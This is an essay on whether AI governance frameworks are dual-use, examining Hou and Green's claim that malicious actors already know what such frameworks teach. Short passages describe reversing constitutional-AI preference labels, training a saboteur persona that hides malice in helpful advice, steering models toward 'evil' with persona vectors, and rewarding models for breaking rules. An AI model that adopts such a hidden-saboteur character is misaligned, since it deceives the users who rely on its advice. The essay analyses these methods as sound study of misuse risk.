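# The dual-use problem of AI governance frameworks

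## What is the claim that a governance framework is dual-use?

An AI governance framework is a structured account of how people should develop, direct or deploy artificial intelligence, and of who should decide. It may be a scholarly model, a policy or a law. Knowledge or a tool is dual-use if someone made it for a beneficial purpose but it can also serve a harmful one. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from AI: a program that finds flaws in software can help both the people who patch them and the people who exploit them, and a system that lets a government make sense of vast streams of data could also let it watch and control its population. A framework is harder to picture as dual-use because it contains ideas about how a society and a technology fit together, rather than software or a recipe. Calling it dual-use means claiming that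 those ideas can guide people who want to use AI for harm, as well as the people it was written for.

Betty Li Hou and Brian Patrick Green made that claim about their own work in *A Multi-Level Framework for the AI Alignment Problem* (2023), which proposes a way of thinking about whose values AI should follow. In an appendix, they conceded that bad actors could use the framework too, but argued that bad actors already understand such things, so the paper mostly helps everybody else. Hou had recently graduated in computer science from Santa Clara University in California, where Green directs technology ethics at the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics. They presented the paper in December 2022 at a workshop on machine learning safety at NeurIPS, a leading conference in the field. It was one of ten papers to win a best paper award there, according to the Markkula Center's *Trusting the Process*.

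### Four levels and one example

Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals or values that some person or group intends. This definition doesn't specify whose goals these are, and Bengio and colleagues list developers, users, particular communities and society as a whole as candidates. Hou and Green use the word in the more demanding sense of making AI systems compatible with human moral values. They split the problem into a technical part (how to encode values in a machine reliably) and a normative part (which values to encode, if any), and address the second.

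They propose that the normative question arises at four levels, and that the answers have to fit one another. At the individual and familial level, people decide what makes a life go well, whom to emulate and what to sacrifice. The organizational level includes companies, universities, churches and social movements, as well as state and local governments. Each of these has some measure of success and builds its values into what it makes. At the national level, countries have their own goals for AI. One country might seek power, build up a domestic AI industry and regulate AI to nudge users towards particular views, while another might value freedom and leave firms to compete. The global level concerns what humanity as a whole wants from its future. Higher and lower levels influence each other, as when a nation passes laws that bind a company, or customers and voters push back from below.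 Some bodies sit between levels, such as the European Union, whose data protection law has had a major influence on the internet.

The worked example is content moderation, the policing of harmful posts on online platforms, much of which is automated. Hou and Green cite Google's figure that automatic flagging led to the review of over 90% of the videos YouTube removed between April and June 2022. They begin with the relationship between company and individual. A platform earns money from advertising and wants people to stay, so its algorithm favours posts that draw likes, comments and shares, and shows each user more of what held their attention before. Users then see fewer opinions that differ from their own and become more polarized. Hou and Green cite the attacks on minorities in Myanmar as an example of the worst consequences.

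At the national level, the paper finds that American law does not correct the problem, because it requires platforms to address little beyond copyright infringement and criminal activity such as the sharing of child sexual abuse material. A company can therefore obey the law and still cause harm, including in countries that had no part in writing it. At the global level, the paper offers no remedy. It considers international governance of content infeasible in a pluralistic world, and claims only that its framework helps diagnose the problem. Someone who understands the diagnosis knows at which level a platform's incentives diverge from its users' interests, and so where to intervene, but the diagnosis does not determine the purpose of the intervention.

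### The questionnaire behind the concession

The concession appears in answers to a form called the X-risk sheet. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) designed it in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* to help researchers assess how their paper affects existential risk from AI, meaning risk that could permanently curtail humanity's long-term potential. Seven of the sheet's fifteen items have room for a written answer, and the other eight have a box to tick. Items 1 to 8 concern a paper's long-term influence on advanced AI. Items 9 to 14 concern the safety-capabilities balance, which is how far safety has advanced relative to the general abilities of AI systems, and item 15 is for anything else. Hendrycks and Mazeika describe item 10 as a devil's advocate question, meant to press authors to name the drawbacks of their own work.

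The X-risk sheet seems to have prompted the concession. *A Multilevel Framework for the AI Alignment Problem* (Hou and Green, July 2022) had presented the same four levels and the same example without a sheet or any mention of misuse of the framework. The organisers of the NeurIPS workshop then set aside half of their $100,000 in prizes for authors who explained how their work bears on existential risk (*NeurIPS ML Safety Workshop 2022*). The appendix is a set of short answers from which a reader has to piece the argument together, so it would be unfair to read it as a worked-out defence.

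In item 2, where authors name the hazards that their work directly affects, Hou and Green write that any real solution to existential risk must take all the levels into account, and that their work makes this clear. They also warn that someone could use the same knowledge to optimize misalignment across the levels. They do not consider this new, because certain nations and groups have already exploited AI-moderated systems in that way, whereas the constructive side, in their view, had stayed implicit.

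Item 9 requires an explanation of how the work improves safety more than it improves general capabilities. The paper responds that anyone who wants to advance capabilities should first consider safety in its social setting, and says it shows how. It acknowledges that those capabilities "could be directed towards bad ends in a more comprehensive way", but argues that the nations that act as spoilers in international affairs seem to understand this already, and that the lesson is for the nations, organizations and individuals who wish to improve the world.

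Under item 10, Hou and Green say that bad actors could sow conflicting alignments across AI systems or subtly steer AI towards a single very bad misalignment. Safety would suffer if someone built an artificial general intelligence (AGI, a hypothetical system that equals or surpasses people at nearly all cognitive tasks) in either way. They answer that confusion, conflict between levels and deliberate abuse are already almost the normal condition of AI work, so greater clarity will probably move people of good intent towards improvement. They drop most of this hedging by item 15, where they say that those who want to do evil already know how at the tactical, operational and strategic levels, and that the dual use is therefore "essentially useless for those motivated by malice".

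### The argument in steps

Taken together, the answers make up an argument of five steps:

1. An account of how values at different levels of society interact could guide people who want to direct AI to harmful ends.
2. Malicious actors already understand those interactions and exploit them.
3. Well-intentioned actors mostly do not understand them, or have only an implicit grasp of them.
4. Publication therefore helps well-intentioned actors more than it helps malicious ones.
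5. So publication improves safety on balance.

The already-known reply is the argument that publication adds little harm because malicious actors already know the content. It is a claim about counterfactual effect, the difference between what happens with a publication and what would have happened without it. Refuting it requires evidence that reading the paper led a dictator, for example, to do something worse, sooner or more competently. Evidence that the dictator read it is not enough.

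Hou and Green offer little evidence that malicious actors already understand the material. Apart from general references to spoiler nations and unnamed groups, they have only the case of Myanmar, for which their 2022 version cites a New York Times report on posts by the country's military. That case shows that a malicious actor could exploit a platform, but not that it understood how company incentives, American law and global expectations combine. An army that spreads hatred through a ranking algorithm need only have found one weak point. Under item 9, Hou and Green concede that the danger they see lies in comprehensiveness. If bad actors understand only parts of the material, they would learn something from a comprehensive account, just as Hou and Green hope everybody else will. The item 15 answer therefore holds only if malicious actors already understand all of it, and testing that claim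 takes more cases than the appendix contains.

### What the argument takes for granted

Hou and Green's premises do not support their conclusion without further assumptions, which they do not state. One is that a publication does harm only by teaching people something they didn't know. But an official may already know how to censor a platform and still gain from a respected framework that gives him a justification for doing it. Under item 3, Hou and Green themselves warn that alignment methods which merely enable nations to align their populations with the government would empower oppressive autocracies. In that scenario, well-meaning researchers supply the means, so the harm does not depend on what the autocrat already knew.

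The argument also relies on malicious actors being a fixed group, made up of spoiler nations and others who already know how to sow discord. But the group changes as less scrupulous governments replace fallen ones, companies change hands, and people with a grievance and no experience form small groups. Material that an established intelligence service mastered years ago may be new to them, so the argument could be true of every bad actor at publication and become false later.

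On the benefit side, Hou and Green assume that well-intentioned readers will act on what they learn, but their own example gives some reason to doubt this. They observe that AI typically comes from organizations whose primary motive is often to make money. A manager who learns from the paper that engagement ranking polarizes users still answers to the same shareholders. At the global level, Hou and Green see no feasible remedy. The framework may well improve such readers' understanding, but that doesn't make AI safer if they lack the power or incentive to change anything.

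There is also a gap between the last two steps, which go from who gains more help to whether the world is safer. Suppose publication teaches a thousand civil servants a good deal and one secret police force a little. Well-intentioned readers have gained far more, but whether safety improves depends on what each party does next. A slight gain in skill for a powerful police force could outweigh much larger gains elsewhere. Hou and Green may still be right about the net effect on safety, but they do not try to work it out, and perhaps one would not expect them to in a one-paragraph answer on a form.

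### Amount of capability and direction of capability

Much of the difficulty in assessing the appendix comes from item 9 itself. By general capabilities, Hendrycks and Mazeika mean an AI system's broad abilities, such as accuracy on typical tasks, reasoning and sequential decision-making, whatever their purpose. The item addresses the worry that safety work will improve these abilities as a by-product, which they call a capabilities externality. A paper about four levels of society is very unlikely to have this effect, since distinguishing the national level from the global level doesn't make a model reason better. One sentence saying so would have answered the item. The designers give this kind of answer in a sample sheet for a theoretical paper on why AI agents tend to seek power, stating that the work has no capabilities externalities and therefore improves the balance.

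Hou and Green come close to this claim under item 10, where they allow that their framework speeds up general capabilities only in the way any comprehensive model of society might. Under item 9, though, they mostly discuss whether the framework could change the ends that capabilities serve. Those ends can change independently of how capable AI systems are. A faster chip increases capability without determining how it is used, and a change of government can redirect every AI system that a state owns without making any of them more capable.

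The form makes the confusion easy because in item 10 Hendrycks and Mazeika ask about anything that hastens general capabilities "or the onset of x-risks", and their sample answers cover both. For Jiminy Cricket, a set of text adventure games for testing whether AI agents behave morally, the drawback they list is a modification that made sampling from the language model GPT-2 more efficient, which concerns amount. For a method of anomaly detection, they list the danger that totalitarian regimes could use such detectors to entrench themselves, which concerns direction, and the chance that the research could feed into better learning techniques, which again concerns amount. Another sample covers a tool that finds hidden backdoors in neural networks. The designers observe that reliable detection might lead armies to trust AI more and so to weaponize it, but they suspect that the incentives to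 weaponize AI would be strong anyway. Hou and Green reply in the same way, arguing that the harm would occur without the publication, so the publication adds little to it.

Misuse is the deliberate use of AI, or of knowledge about AI, to cause harm, and it doesn't require the system to malfunction. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) starts from a narrow technical definition, on which an AI system is aligned if it tries to do what its designers or users want. A system that obediently helps an official repress people is very well aligned by that definition. *Position* (2026) describes alignment methods as "purpose-agnostic tools" on similar grounds. Hou and Green would call the same system very badly misaligned, because they measure alignment against moral values. Under either definition, the system may be exactly as capable as it was before the official used it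 for repression.

A schematic formula in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) helps to locate where a framework could make a difference:

$$C_{\text{user,eff}} = f_{\text{amp}}(C_{\text{user}}, C_{\text{AI}}, X)$$

Here $C_{\text{user}}$ is what a person can do unaided, $C_{\text{AI}}$ is the capability of the AI system, and $X$ is the relevant outside access available to the two together. The function $f_{\text{amp}}$ combines them into what the person can do with assistance. A capabilities externality raises $C_{\text{AI}}$. A governance framework does not change $C_{\text{AI}}$, but if it teaches a malicious reader anything, it raises $C_{\text{user}}$, because the reader becomes better at using a system of the same capability against a target. The reply that the material is already known amounts to the claim that $C_{\text{user}}$ stays the same for people who mean harm and rises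 for people who mean well. Measurements of what AI systems can do cannot test this claim, because it concerns what particular people knew before they read the paper.

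## How could an account of good use help someone do harm?

A governance framework such as Hou and Green's describes who influences whom and lists outcomes to avoid. A hostile reader could use the description to plan where to apply pressure, or treat the outcomes to avoid as goals.

### What kind of information a framework carries

In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that spreading true information will cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He distinguishes six modes by which such information travels. Two of them, what a message reveals about its sender and how vividly the sender puts it, matter little here. The other four are data, ideas, templates and attention.

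A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. The four levels contain no such data. A framework could carry a data hazard if its writers included details such as a list of systems that a regulator fails to monitor, but they could usually cut such a list without weakening the argument.

An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without a detailed specification. Bostrom's example is the idea of using a fission reaction to make a bomb. That may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs, because it identifies the mechanism and the remaining work is engineering. Frameworks also consist largely of general ideas, but the idea that values at different levels of society affect one another doesn't identify a particular mechanism, so a malicious reader would still have almost all of the work to do.

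Bostrom defines a template hazard more loosely, as the risk of presenting a template that others can imitate. He has in mind organizational structures that a competitor might copy, and bad role models. A framework that lays out a licensing body, a register of incidents or a chain of authority is fairly literally a template, because another government could copy the structure and staff it for a different purpose. Hou and Green do not design an institution, so this hazard applies much more to laws than to their paper.

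The most relevant category is the attention hazard, in which drawing attention to potent ideas or data raises the risk, even when these are already "known". An adversary has countless ways to do harm and must search for the best one, so anyone who points out the most promising ones shortens the search. For example, defenders who talk mainly about viral attacks may signal that viruses are a better prospect than conventional explosives. Bostrom adds that the more effectively defenders focus on their greatest vulnerabilities, the more useful their conclusions may be to an adversary.

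The attention hazard is a reason to doubt the reply that the information is already known, because an intelligence officer may know a thousand facts about a foreign society and still gain from learning which three matter. However, Bostrom set out only to catalogue the ways information can do harm, and left open how common or serious they are. Only historical cases can show whether warnings have guided adversaries.

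### The framework as a map of influence

Suppose an agitator wants to turn a country's population against a minority and plans the campaign using only the four levels. The target is at the individual level, so the agitator first looks for what acts on individuals. According to Hou and Green, companies do so through their products, nations through law, and the global level through treaties.

Next, the agitator works out which of these they can influence. Someone outside government cannot write laws or treaties, but Hou and Green observe that companies moderating content sometimes respond most to feedback from individual users. A small group can use that feedback and engagement ranking to influence the company, which then influences everybody else.

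The agitator must then consider who might intervene. The paper's diagnosis of the national and global levels suggests that neither will. The paper also describes individuals' influence on those levels as "quite underdeveloped". The agitator now has a target, a means of influencing it and an estimate of the resistance, all from passages written for reformers. A hostile government would use the same levels differently, since it can bind companies by law and reach their users through them.

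It is less clear that the agitator has learned much. Hou and Green mention nearly all of the twelve possible one-way links between the four levels, so knowing the links does not narrow the agitator's search. Their worked example does narrow it, because they single out the relationship between company and user as a major misalignment and identify the levels that fail to correct it. If the paper carries an attention hazard, it is in this example. Hou and Green could not remove the hazard without removing the diagnosis, which is the part a reformer most needs.

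The map also lacks quantities. Hou and Green do not estimate how much user feedback changes a moderation policy, what that feedback costs to produce, or how long legislators take to react. They compare misalignment to a water balloon, which bulges in one place when squeezed in another, to warn reformers against fixing only one level. A malicious planner faces the same problem, because a push at one level has effects elsewhere that the map does not predict. Anyone who wanted to act on the map would have to study a particular company, law and population, and that study would provide most of the useful knowledge.

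### Reversing a specification

The other way to do harm is to reverse a standard of good outcomes, which is possible only if the standard is precise enough to have an opposite. Engineers have reversed such standards at least three times, twice on purpose and once by accident.

Vanderelst and Winfield (2016), in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, built a version of the shell game, in which a player has to guess which cup hides a ball. They used two humanoid robots, each 60 centimetres tall, in an arena with two positions on the floor that served as a right and a wrong button. One robot stood in for a human player who did not know which was which. The other was an assistant that had this information. About once a second, the assistant's software generated five possible actions: do nothing, walk to either button, or point at either button. It predicted where both robots would end up after each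 action, and scored each prediction with the formula

$$q_{n,j} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(d_{n,j} - t)}}$$

Here $d_{n,j}$ is the predicted final distance between agent $j$ and the wrong button after action $n$, and $\beta$ and $t$ are constants, set to 10 and 0.25. An agent that finishes on the wrong button scores about 0.08, and one that finishes far from it scores close to 1. The software calculated this value for the human player ($q_{n,h}$) and for the assistant ($q_{n,e}$). One line of code then determined the total score $q_n$ of each action, and Vanderelst and Winfield wrote that line in three ways:

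- For an ethical robot, $q_n = q_{n,h}$, so only the player's outcome counts.
- For an egoistic robot, $q_n = q_{n,e}$, so only the assistant's outcome counts.
- For an aggressive robot, $q_n = -q_{n,h}$, so the worst outcome for the player scores highest.

The assistant took the action with the highest total if the best and worst options differed by more than 0.2. The ethical version waved the player away from the wrong button and otherwise did not intervene. The egoistic version walked to the right button itself, whatever the player was doing. The aggressive version pointed to the wrong button when the player was heading for the right one, and did nothing when the player was already making a mistake.

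Vanderelst and Winfield conclude that building ethical robots necessarily makes unethical ones easier to build, because a machine needs the same understanding of people to help them as to hurt them. Their experiment is small, with three repetitions of each situation in the published traces, and its player always followed the assistant's advice, whereas a person would probably stop trusting the assistant after losing a few times. Vanderelst and Winfield also consider making robots verify their ethical rules with a secure server before they can operate, but doubt that this would deter a determined designer. They call instead for governance frameworks backed by legislation, which are the kind of document that Hou and Green worry about.

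The accidental reversal happened at OpenAI in 2019, when researchers were training GPT-2 on human judgments of its writing. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT-2 from human preferences* (2019) gives the model's size as 774 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. A separate reward model learned to predict the judgments, and GPT-2 then learned to write text that the reward model scored highly. One task was to continue a passage with positive sentiment. According to *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), a rewrite of the code introduced a bug that flipped the sign of the reward. Raters had been told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit continuations, so the model quickly learned to produce nothing else, however innocent the opening. The researchers were asleep while this happened and noticed only after training had finished.

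A simple flip would usually have produced gibberish. To see why, write the total training score as

$$R = r - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}$$

where $r$ is the reward for good text, KL measures how far the model has drifted from ordinary language, and $\beta$ (a different constant from the robots') sets the weight of that penalty. Reversing the whole score gives $-r + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}$, which rewards bad text and also rewards drifting into nonsense. But the same bug flipped the sign of the penalty as well, leaving $-r - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}$. The model therefore pursued the worst possible ratings while still writing fluent English. The researchers suggest a mechanism like the cord with which any worker on a Toyota production line can call a halt, so that a person rating the text could have stopped the training.

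The best-known case began when Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a company that uses AI to find new drugs, had to prepare a conference talk on the dual-use risks of its field. Its software for proposing molecules normally penalized predicted toxicity. *Using Artificial Intelligence Drug Discovery to Design Chemical Weapons*, a forum post, quotes the researchers as saying they "simply proposed to invert this logic". Tech Brew's *Drug discovery AI can be inverted to create chemical weapons, scientists find* (2022) reports that the altered software was producing deadly designs in under six hours. It produced thousands, which Patja, Sewell and colleagues (2022), in *Sean Ekins and Filippa Lentzos on a Teachable Moment for Dual-Use*, describe as at least as toxic as the nerve agent VX.

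*Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (King's College London, 2022) says that a thought experiment had turned into a computational proof. A proof on a computer is still a long way from a weapon. In *A different shade of grey*, a response to Fabio Urbina and his co-authors, von Csefalvay (2022) calls the danger unreasonable and remarks that the world already has enough chemical warfare agents. His objection resembles the already-known reply, since an attacker who has a workable weapon gains little from a list of alternatives. It does not cover an attacker who might find one of the new designs easier to obtain or harder to detect.

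In all three cases, the reversal left the system's abilities intact: the robot could still make predictions, GPT-2 could still write fluent English, and the software could still propose molecules. The cases differ in how much knowledge the safety component contributed. The robots' scoring rule contained almost none, since anybody can work out that the opposite of helping a player win is making the player lose. The toxicity predictor contained a great deal of knowledge about what harms people. Reversing a specification gives a malicious actor something new only if its list of things to avoid contains knowledge the actor could not easily have supplied.

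The precision of an account also affects how much harm it could help someone do. In *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, Yudkowsky (2017) proposes that designers of an AGI should keep it far, in the space of possible designs, from any system whose outcome would be worse than killing everyone quickly. His example is an AGI that contains an exact statement of human values, written as a function $V$. Changing one sign would turn it into a system that maximizes $-V$. If the AGI had only a rough idea of human values, the same change would produce a less exact opposite of them.

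By this standard, the four levels contain little to reverse. Hou and Green mostly pose questions for others to answer, such as what counts as success for an organization or what purpose human existence serves. They firmly require only that the levels fit together, and levels can fail to fit in many ways, most of which benefit nobody. The aggressive robot had only one wrong button to point at, but a planner told to maximize misalignment would still have to decide which misalignment to bring about, and the framework does not help with that choice.

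### From scores to sentences

A sentence can have several opposites, so reversing a rule does not produce a single harmful goal. For example, the negation of a rule that police must not identify people in a crowd without a warrant is that they may do so, which gives them permission but no reason to act. To turn the rule into a harmful goal, someone has to decide whom to identify and what to do to them. That person then needs cameras, staff and enough authority to use them. In the formula for assisted capability from *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, reading the rule might raise $C_{\text{user}}$ a little, but it does not change the outside access $X$.

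AI developers have found ways to narrow this gap between text and action. In constitutional AI, a written list of principles, known as a constitution, guides a model's training. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes how this works. The model first criticizes and revises its own answers according to the principles, and learns from the revised versions. A feedback model then compares pairs of answers using a randomly chosen principle, and the probabilities it assigns to each answer become numerical preference labels for further training. Once a principle has been converted into these labels, whoever controls the training can reverse them, so that the model learns to prefer the answers that fit the principle less well.

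The constitution can be very short. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, wrote about ten first-person sentences for each of eleven characters and trained three small open models on them. Most of the characters were harmless, such as a poetic assistant and a sarcastic one, but one was a saboteur that hid malice in apparently helpful advice. The same procedure produced all eleven, with little or no effect on the models' scores on common benchmarks of general capability.

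This experiment shows that a malicious text can take effect, but it does little to show that a benevolent text is dangerous. Maiya and colleagues wrote the saboteur's constitution by hand, and anyone who can write ten malicious sentences doesn't need a benevolent text to invert. Someone who wanted a malicious assistant would gain more from the training procedure and the open models. In *Reverse Constitutional AI*, Fang, Luo and colleagues (2026) did invert a constitution meant to make a model harmless, to generate material for testing safeguards, but they found that pursuing the inverted goal alone tended to make the output incoherent.

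Researchers can also reverse some traits without retraining. A persona vector is a direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to a character trait, and software can find it from a verbal description of the trait. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that adding the vector for "evil" strengthens that trait, while subtracting it suppresses it. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) applied the same arithmetic to models playing games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, using a positive coefficient to steer towards a trait and a negative one to steer away from it.

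Even here, reversal is less straightforward than it was for the robots. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) argues that training makes some traits natural to a model and leaves others hard to steer at all, so a trait does not work like a slider. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) trained models on written rules and then rewarded them for breaking those rules. The models' character eroded only partly outside the narrow behaviour being rewarded. The paper also notes that its method requires control over the training reward, and calls this a somewhat unrealistic assumption about an attacker. The assumption is more realistic for the company that trains a model, or for a state that can give that company orders.

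Outside AI training, the closest equivalent to a scoring rule that a machine follows is a law that an agency enforces. An official who rewrites the legal definition of harmful content redirects existing inspectors, budgets and court orders, much as one line of code redirected the robot's predictions. Unlike the robot, the agency's staff and the courts can refuse to go along. A workshop paper has no agency to enforce it, so a reader who wants to misuse it must already control an agency or find a way to build one.

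## Do malicious actors already know what a framework teaches?

The people best placed to act on a governance framework, such as platform owners or officials who run a ministry, are also the most likely to know its content already. Hou and Green assume the same is true of malicious actors in general when they reply that such actors already know what a framework teaches. Security writers have argued over this kind of reply since the 1850s, mostly about locks and software, and their arguments help show when it works.

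### Rogues and locksmiths

In the early 1850s, the American locksmith A. C. Hobbs picked two well-regarded English locks, one made by Bramah and the other by Chubb. Some people thought it wrong to discuss such weaknesses openly because doing so would teach dishonest people how to break in. *Rudimentary Treatise on the Construction of Locks* (Hobbs and Dodd, 1853) called this a fallacy, saying that rogues "already know much more than we can teach them" and had understood lock-picking long before locksmiths discussed it. An excerpt that circulates online is credited to Charles Tomlinson, who edited the book.

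Hobbs and Dodd compared the dispute to a then-recent scandal over adulterated milk in London. Timid people had feared that exposing the methods would teach milkmen to cheat, but milkmen already knew them, and only the customers learned anything. This reply is strongest for people who do harm as a trade, because they learn from practice, as milkmen did by handling milk every day and professional burglars do by handling locks. Someone planning a harm for the first time has no such practice.

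A passage in Price's *A treatise on fire & thief-proof depositories and locks and keys*, from the same decade, contradicts Hobbs and Dodd on the facts. According to the passage, the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* had explained the method nearly twenty years earlier, but very few people knew it until Hobbs taught it to every lock-picker in England who had the tools and dexterity to use it. If that is right, most of the people who could have abused the method learned it through a celebrated demonstration rather than from the published explanation. This is an attention hazard, in which pointing to known information raises the risk.

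The demonstration also helped the defence. According to Price's book, Bramah and Co. refitted their challenge lock with their latest improvements and put it back on display. The lock had been in their window for a long time, and nobody had tried to pick it before Hobbs. Customers who had already bought the older design gained only a warning, unless they paid for a new lock.

### Swire's model of disclosure

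Swire (2004), in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, set out to reconcile two slogans. Computer security experts maintain that there is no security through obscurity, while a wartime poster warned that loose lips sink ships. Swire, a legal scholar, asked how much a disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders, and named the four combinations:

| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
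|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain | Open source |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military and intelligence | Information sharing |

The security blog Shostack + Friends, in *Swire on Disclosure* (2004), called Swire's model semi-mathematical because it ranks effects as high or low without numbers. Hou and Green's argument belongs in the model's open-source cell, since they claim that malicious readers learn almost nothing from publication while well-intentioned readers learn a great deal.

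Swire argues that secrecy protects defenders less in computing than in warfare largely because attackers can try more often. A hidden trap works well against the first assault on a base. Secrecy protects a firewall or a popular program much less, because hackers can easily probe it many times and learn from each attempt. Where attackers learn quickly by trial and error, they will probably soon know whatever a publication could tell them.

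The uses that Hou and Green fear differ in the same way. A propagandist can post thousands of messages, see which ones spread, and learn how a platform's ranking algorithm behaves without reading any theory. Someone who hopes to steer an AGI towards a terrible goal would get very few attempts, perhaps one. A sound account of how companies, nations and international bodies influence one another could give that person a substitute for experience they cannot get. Hou and Green give the same reply in both cases, but it is much more convincing for the propagandist.

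Swire also compares what attackers know to the efficient capital markets hypothesis, which holds that share prices already reflect the available information because so many traders compete to profit from it. Similarly, if enough hackers search a popular program for flaws, one of them has probably found any given flaw before its disclosure. The analogy fits a governance framework less well, because few people have a reason to search for a general theory of how national law interacts with company incentives, and nobody can break into anything with the theory alone.

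Aitel (2004), who worked at the security company Immunity, objected on a mailing list that Swire had treated computer and physical security as too similar. Aitel pointed out that you know if someone has stolen your chair today, but you may not know if someone has hacked your computer. Covert influence campaigns are more like hacking in this respect, because their organisers can learn from each attempt without the targets noticing. Defenders therefore have more to gain from publication than they would if every attack were visible.

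Swire concludes that disclosure benefits defenders more when there are many of them, when no channel reaches only friendly parties, and when no hierarchy can order defenders to improve their defences. Hou and Green's intended readers fit this description, since they include governments, companies and private citizens all over the world, and nobody could brief them all in secret. But the open-source view also assumes that defenders can repair the weaknesses they learn about, which is much less safe to assume for AI.

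### Who gains more from publication

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) examines how far the lessons of computer security apply to AI research. In February 2019, OpenAI withheld the larger versions of GPT-2 because people might use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Other researchers then released similar models and justified doing so with arguments from computer security. A team at the University of Washington built Grover, a model designed to write fake news, and argued that malicious actors could easily build their own. Two master's students at Brown University replicated GPT-2 to show that withholding it was futile. Their replication showed that outsiders could reproduce the model, but not that malicious actors had done so or would have.

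Shevlane and Dafoe distinguish two main factors on the attackers' side. Counterfactual possession is whether attackers would get the knowledge without the publication, by discovering it themselves or learning it from other attackers or someone else's publication. Absorption and application capacity is their ability to understand and use the knowledge, which depends on whether they read such research, how much money and further expertise they would need, and how easily they can use defensive knowledge for attacks.

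Shevlane and Dafoe advise researchers not to excuse a publication by saying that others will soon publish the same thing, and to ask instead, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" Hou and Green could have used this excuse, because they mention that the physicist Max Tegmark had described a multiscale view of alignment on a podcast in July 2022. Their reply instead concerns what malicious actors have worked out for themselves.

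Together, these two factors imply that publication helps some attackers much more than others. It most helps those in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", who can apply the knowledge but could not have discovered it. For the four levels, an experienced intelligence service is probably above the zone, and a lone crank with no followers is below it. A new government's first propaganda office, or an extremist movement with a few competent media staff, might be within it. The zone's position depends on what is published. Computer code helps less capable actors most, whereas a deep scientific insight can help nearly anyone who fell just short of finding it.

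Shevlane and Dafoe also warn against considering only the most capable wrongdoers. States that run disinformation campaigns may well employ researchers who don't need the published literature, but many other actors do need it. Hou and Green make this mistake under item 9 of the X-risk sheet, where they mention only spoiler nations. Under item 1, they blame the social harms of content moderation on "malicious, deluded, or merely ignorant actors", and at least the ignorant ones cannot have mastered the subject already.

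Defenders can already have the knowledge too. Shevlane and Dafoe observe that a company such as Facebook employs many AI researchers and is well placed to discover how people misuse its platform. This weakens Hou and Green's claim that well-intentioned actors have the most to learn. The engineers who designed an engagement algorithm already know that it rewards engagement. Legislators and the public probably learn more from a framework, but they have less direct control over the algorithm.

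How well defenders can respond also depends on how many people will look for a solution, whether a good one exists, and how hard it is to distribute. Software does well on all three. A programmer can often write a patch (a small correction to the code) within weeks, and automatic updates carry it to millions of machines. Physical systems are harder to repair. In 2003, a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and reported no complete fix short of replacing the lock system. Publishing nuclear engineering research helps defenders even less, because a blueprint for a uranium centrifuge does not show anyone how to build better defences, such as bunkers.

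Shevlane and Dafoe argue that AI misuse often exploits social habits, which are hard to change. In their example, criminals used artificial speech to impersonate a chief executive by phone. The fraud worked because people identify one another by voice, a habit too useful to abandon. Software that detects artificial speech might help, but using it could mean monitoring private calls and flagging innocent ones. Attackers can also use a detector to improve their fakes. When Grover's developers removed the generated articles that their detector caught, the detector had more trouble identifying the rest.

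Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication reduces security in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security. They leave out the wider benefits of open science, so a paper that reduces security may still be worth publishing. They also had technical research in mind, such as a text generator, which gives an attacker a tool and leaves society to adapt. A governance framework is about how society might adapt, so it could help with the kind of repair they find difficult, provided that it leads to a remedy somebody can carry out.

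### Myanmar and the milk supply

Hou and Green's one specific case is Myanmar's military, which did not need their framework to spread hatred on Facebook. The book they cite for the case appeared in 2020, two years before the framework. The case is good evidence about one actor, but that actor had the resources of a state and was probably above the Goldilocks zone. A search for past abuses will find only actors who knew enough to commit them. A publication might help people who wanted to do the same and did not know how, but those people have left no record.

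A dispute in 2005 is better evidence for the reply, because the people who gave that reply had to examine a particular paper. The management scientist Lawrence Wein and his student Yifan Liu had analysed how terrorists might poison the American milk supply and what safeguards would prevent it. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* had already accepted their paper when the US health department asked it to delay publication. According to The Scientist, the journal held the paper back for four weeks and then published it as originally accepted. The academy's president explained in an accompanying editorial, *Modeling attacks on the food supply* (Alberts, 2005), that the critical information was already easy to find online.

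This argument is more careful than Hou and Green's, because the reviewers could compare the paper with what was publicly available. But it still infers what terrorists knew from what they could have found. The lock-picking method had also been easy to find, but only for someone who thought to look in the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. Moreover, journals publish papers that add something, and Wein and Liu had combined scattered facts into a model that showed where the milk supply was most vulnerable. The dairy industry needed that result to choose its safeguards, and an attacker might have wanted it to choose where to strike. Hou and Green's framework raises the same difficulty on a smaller scale, since its familiar parts may be more useful in combination than separately.

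### A memo from 1999

The clearest evidence against the reply comes from a malicious actor's own correspondence. After Kabul fell in 2001, the journalist Alan Cullison bought a computer there that had apparently belonged to the head of al-Qaeda's military committee. It held a message of 15 April 1999 about biological and chemical weapons from Ayman al-Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's deputy. René Pita and Rohan Gunaratna quote it in the Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program*. Al-Zawahiri wrote that "we only became aware of them when the enemy drew our attention to them" through repeated warnings about such weapons.

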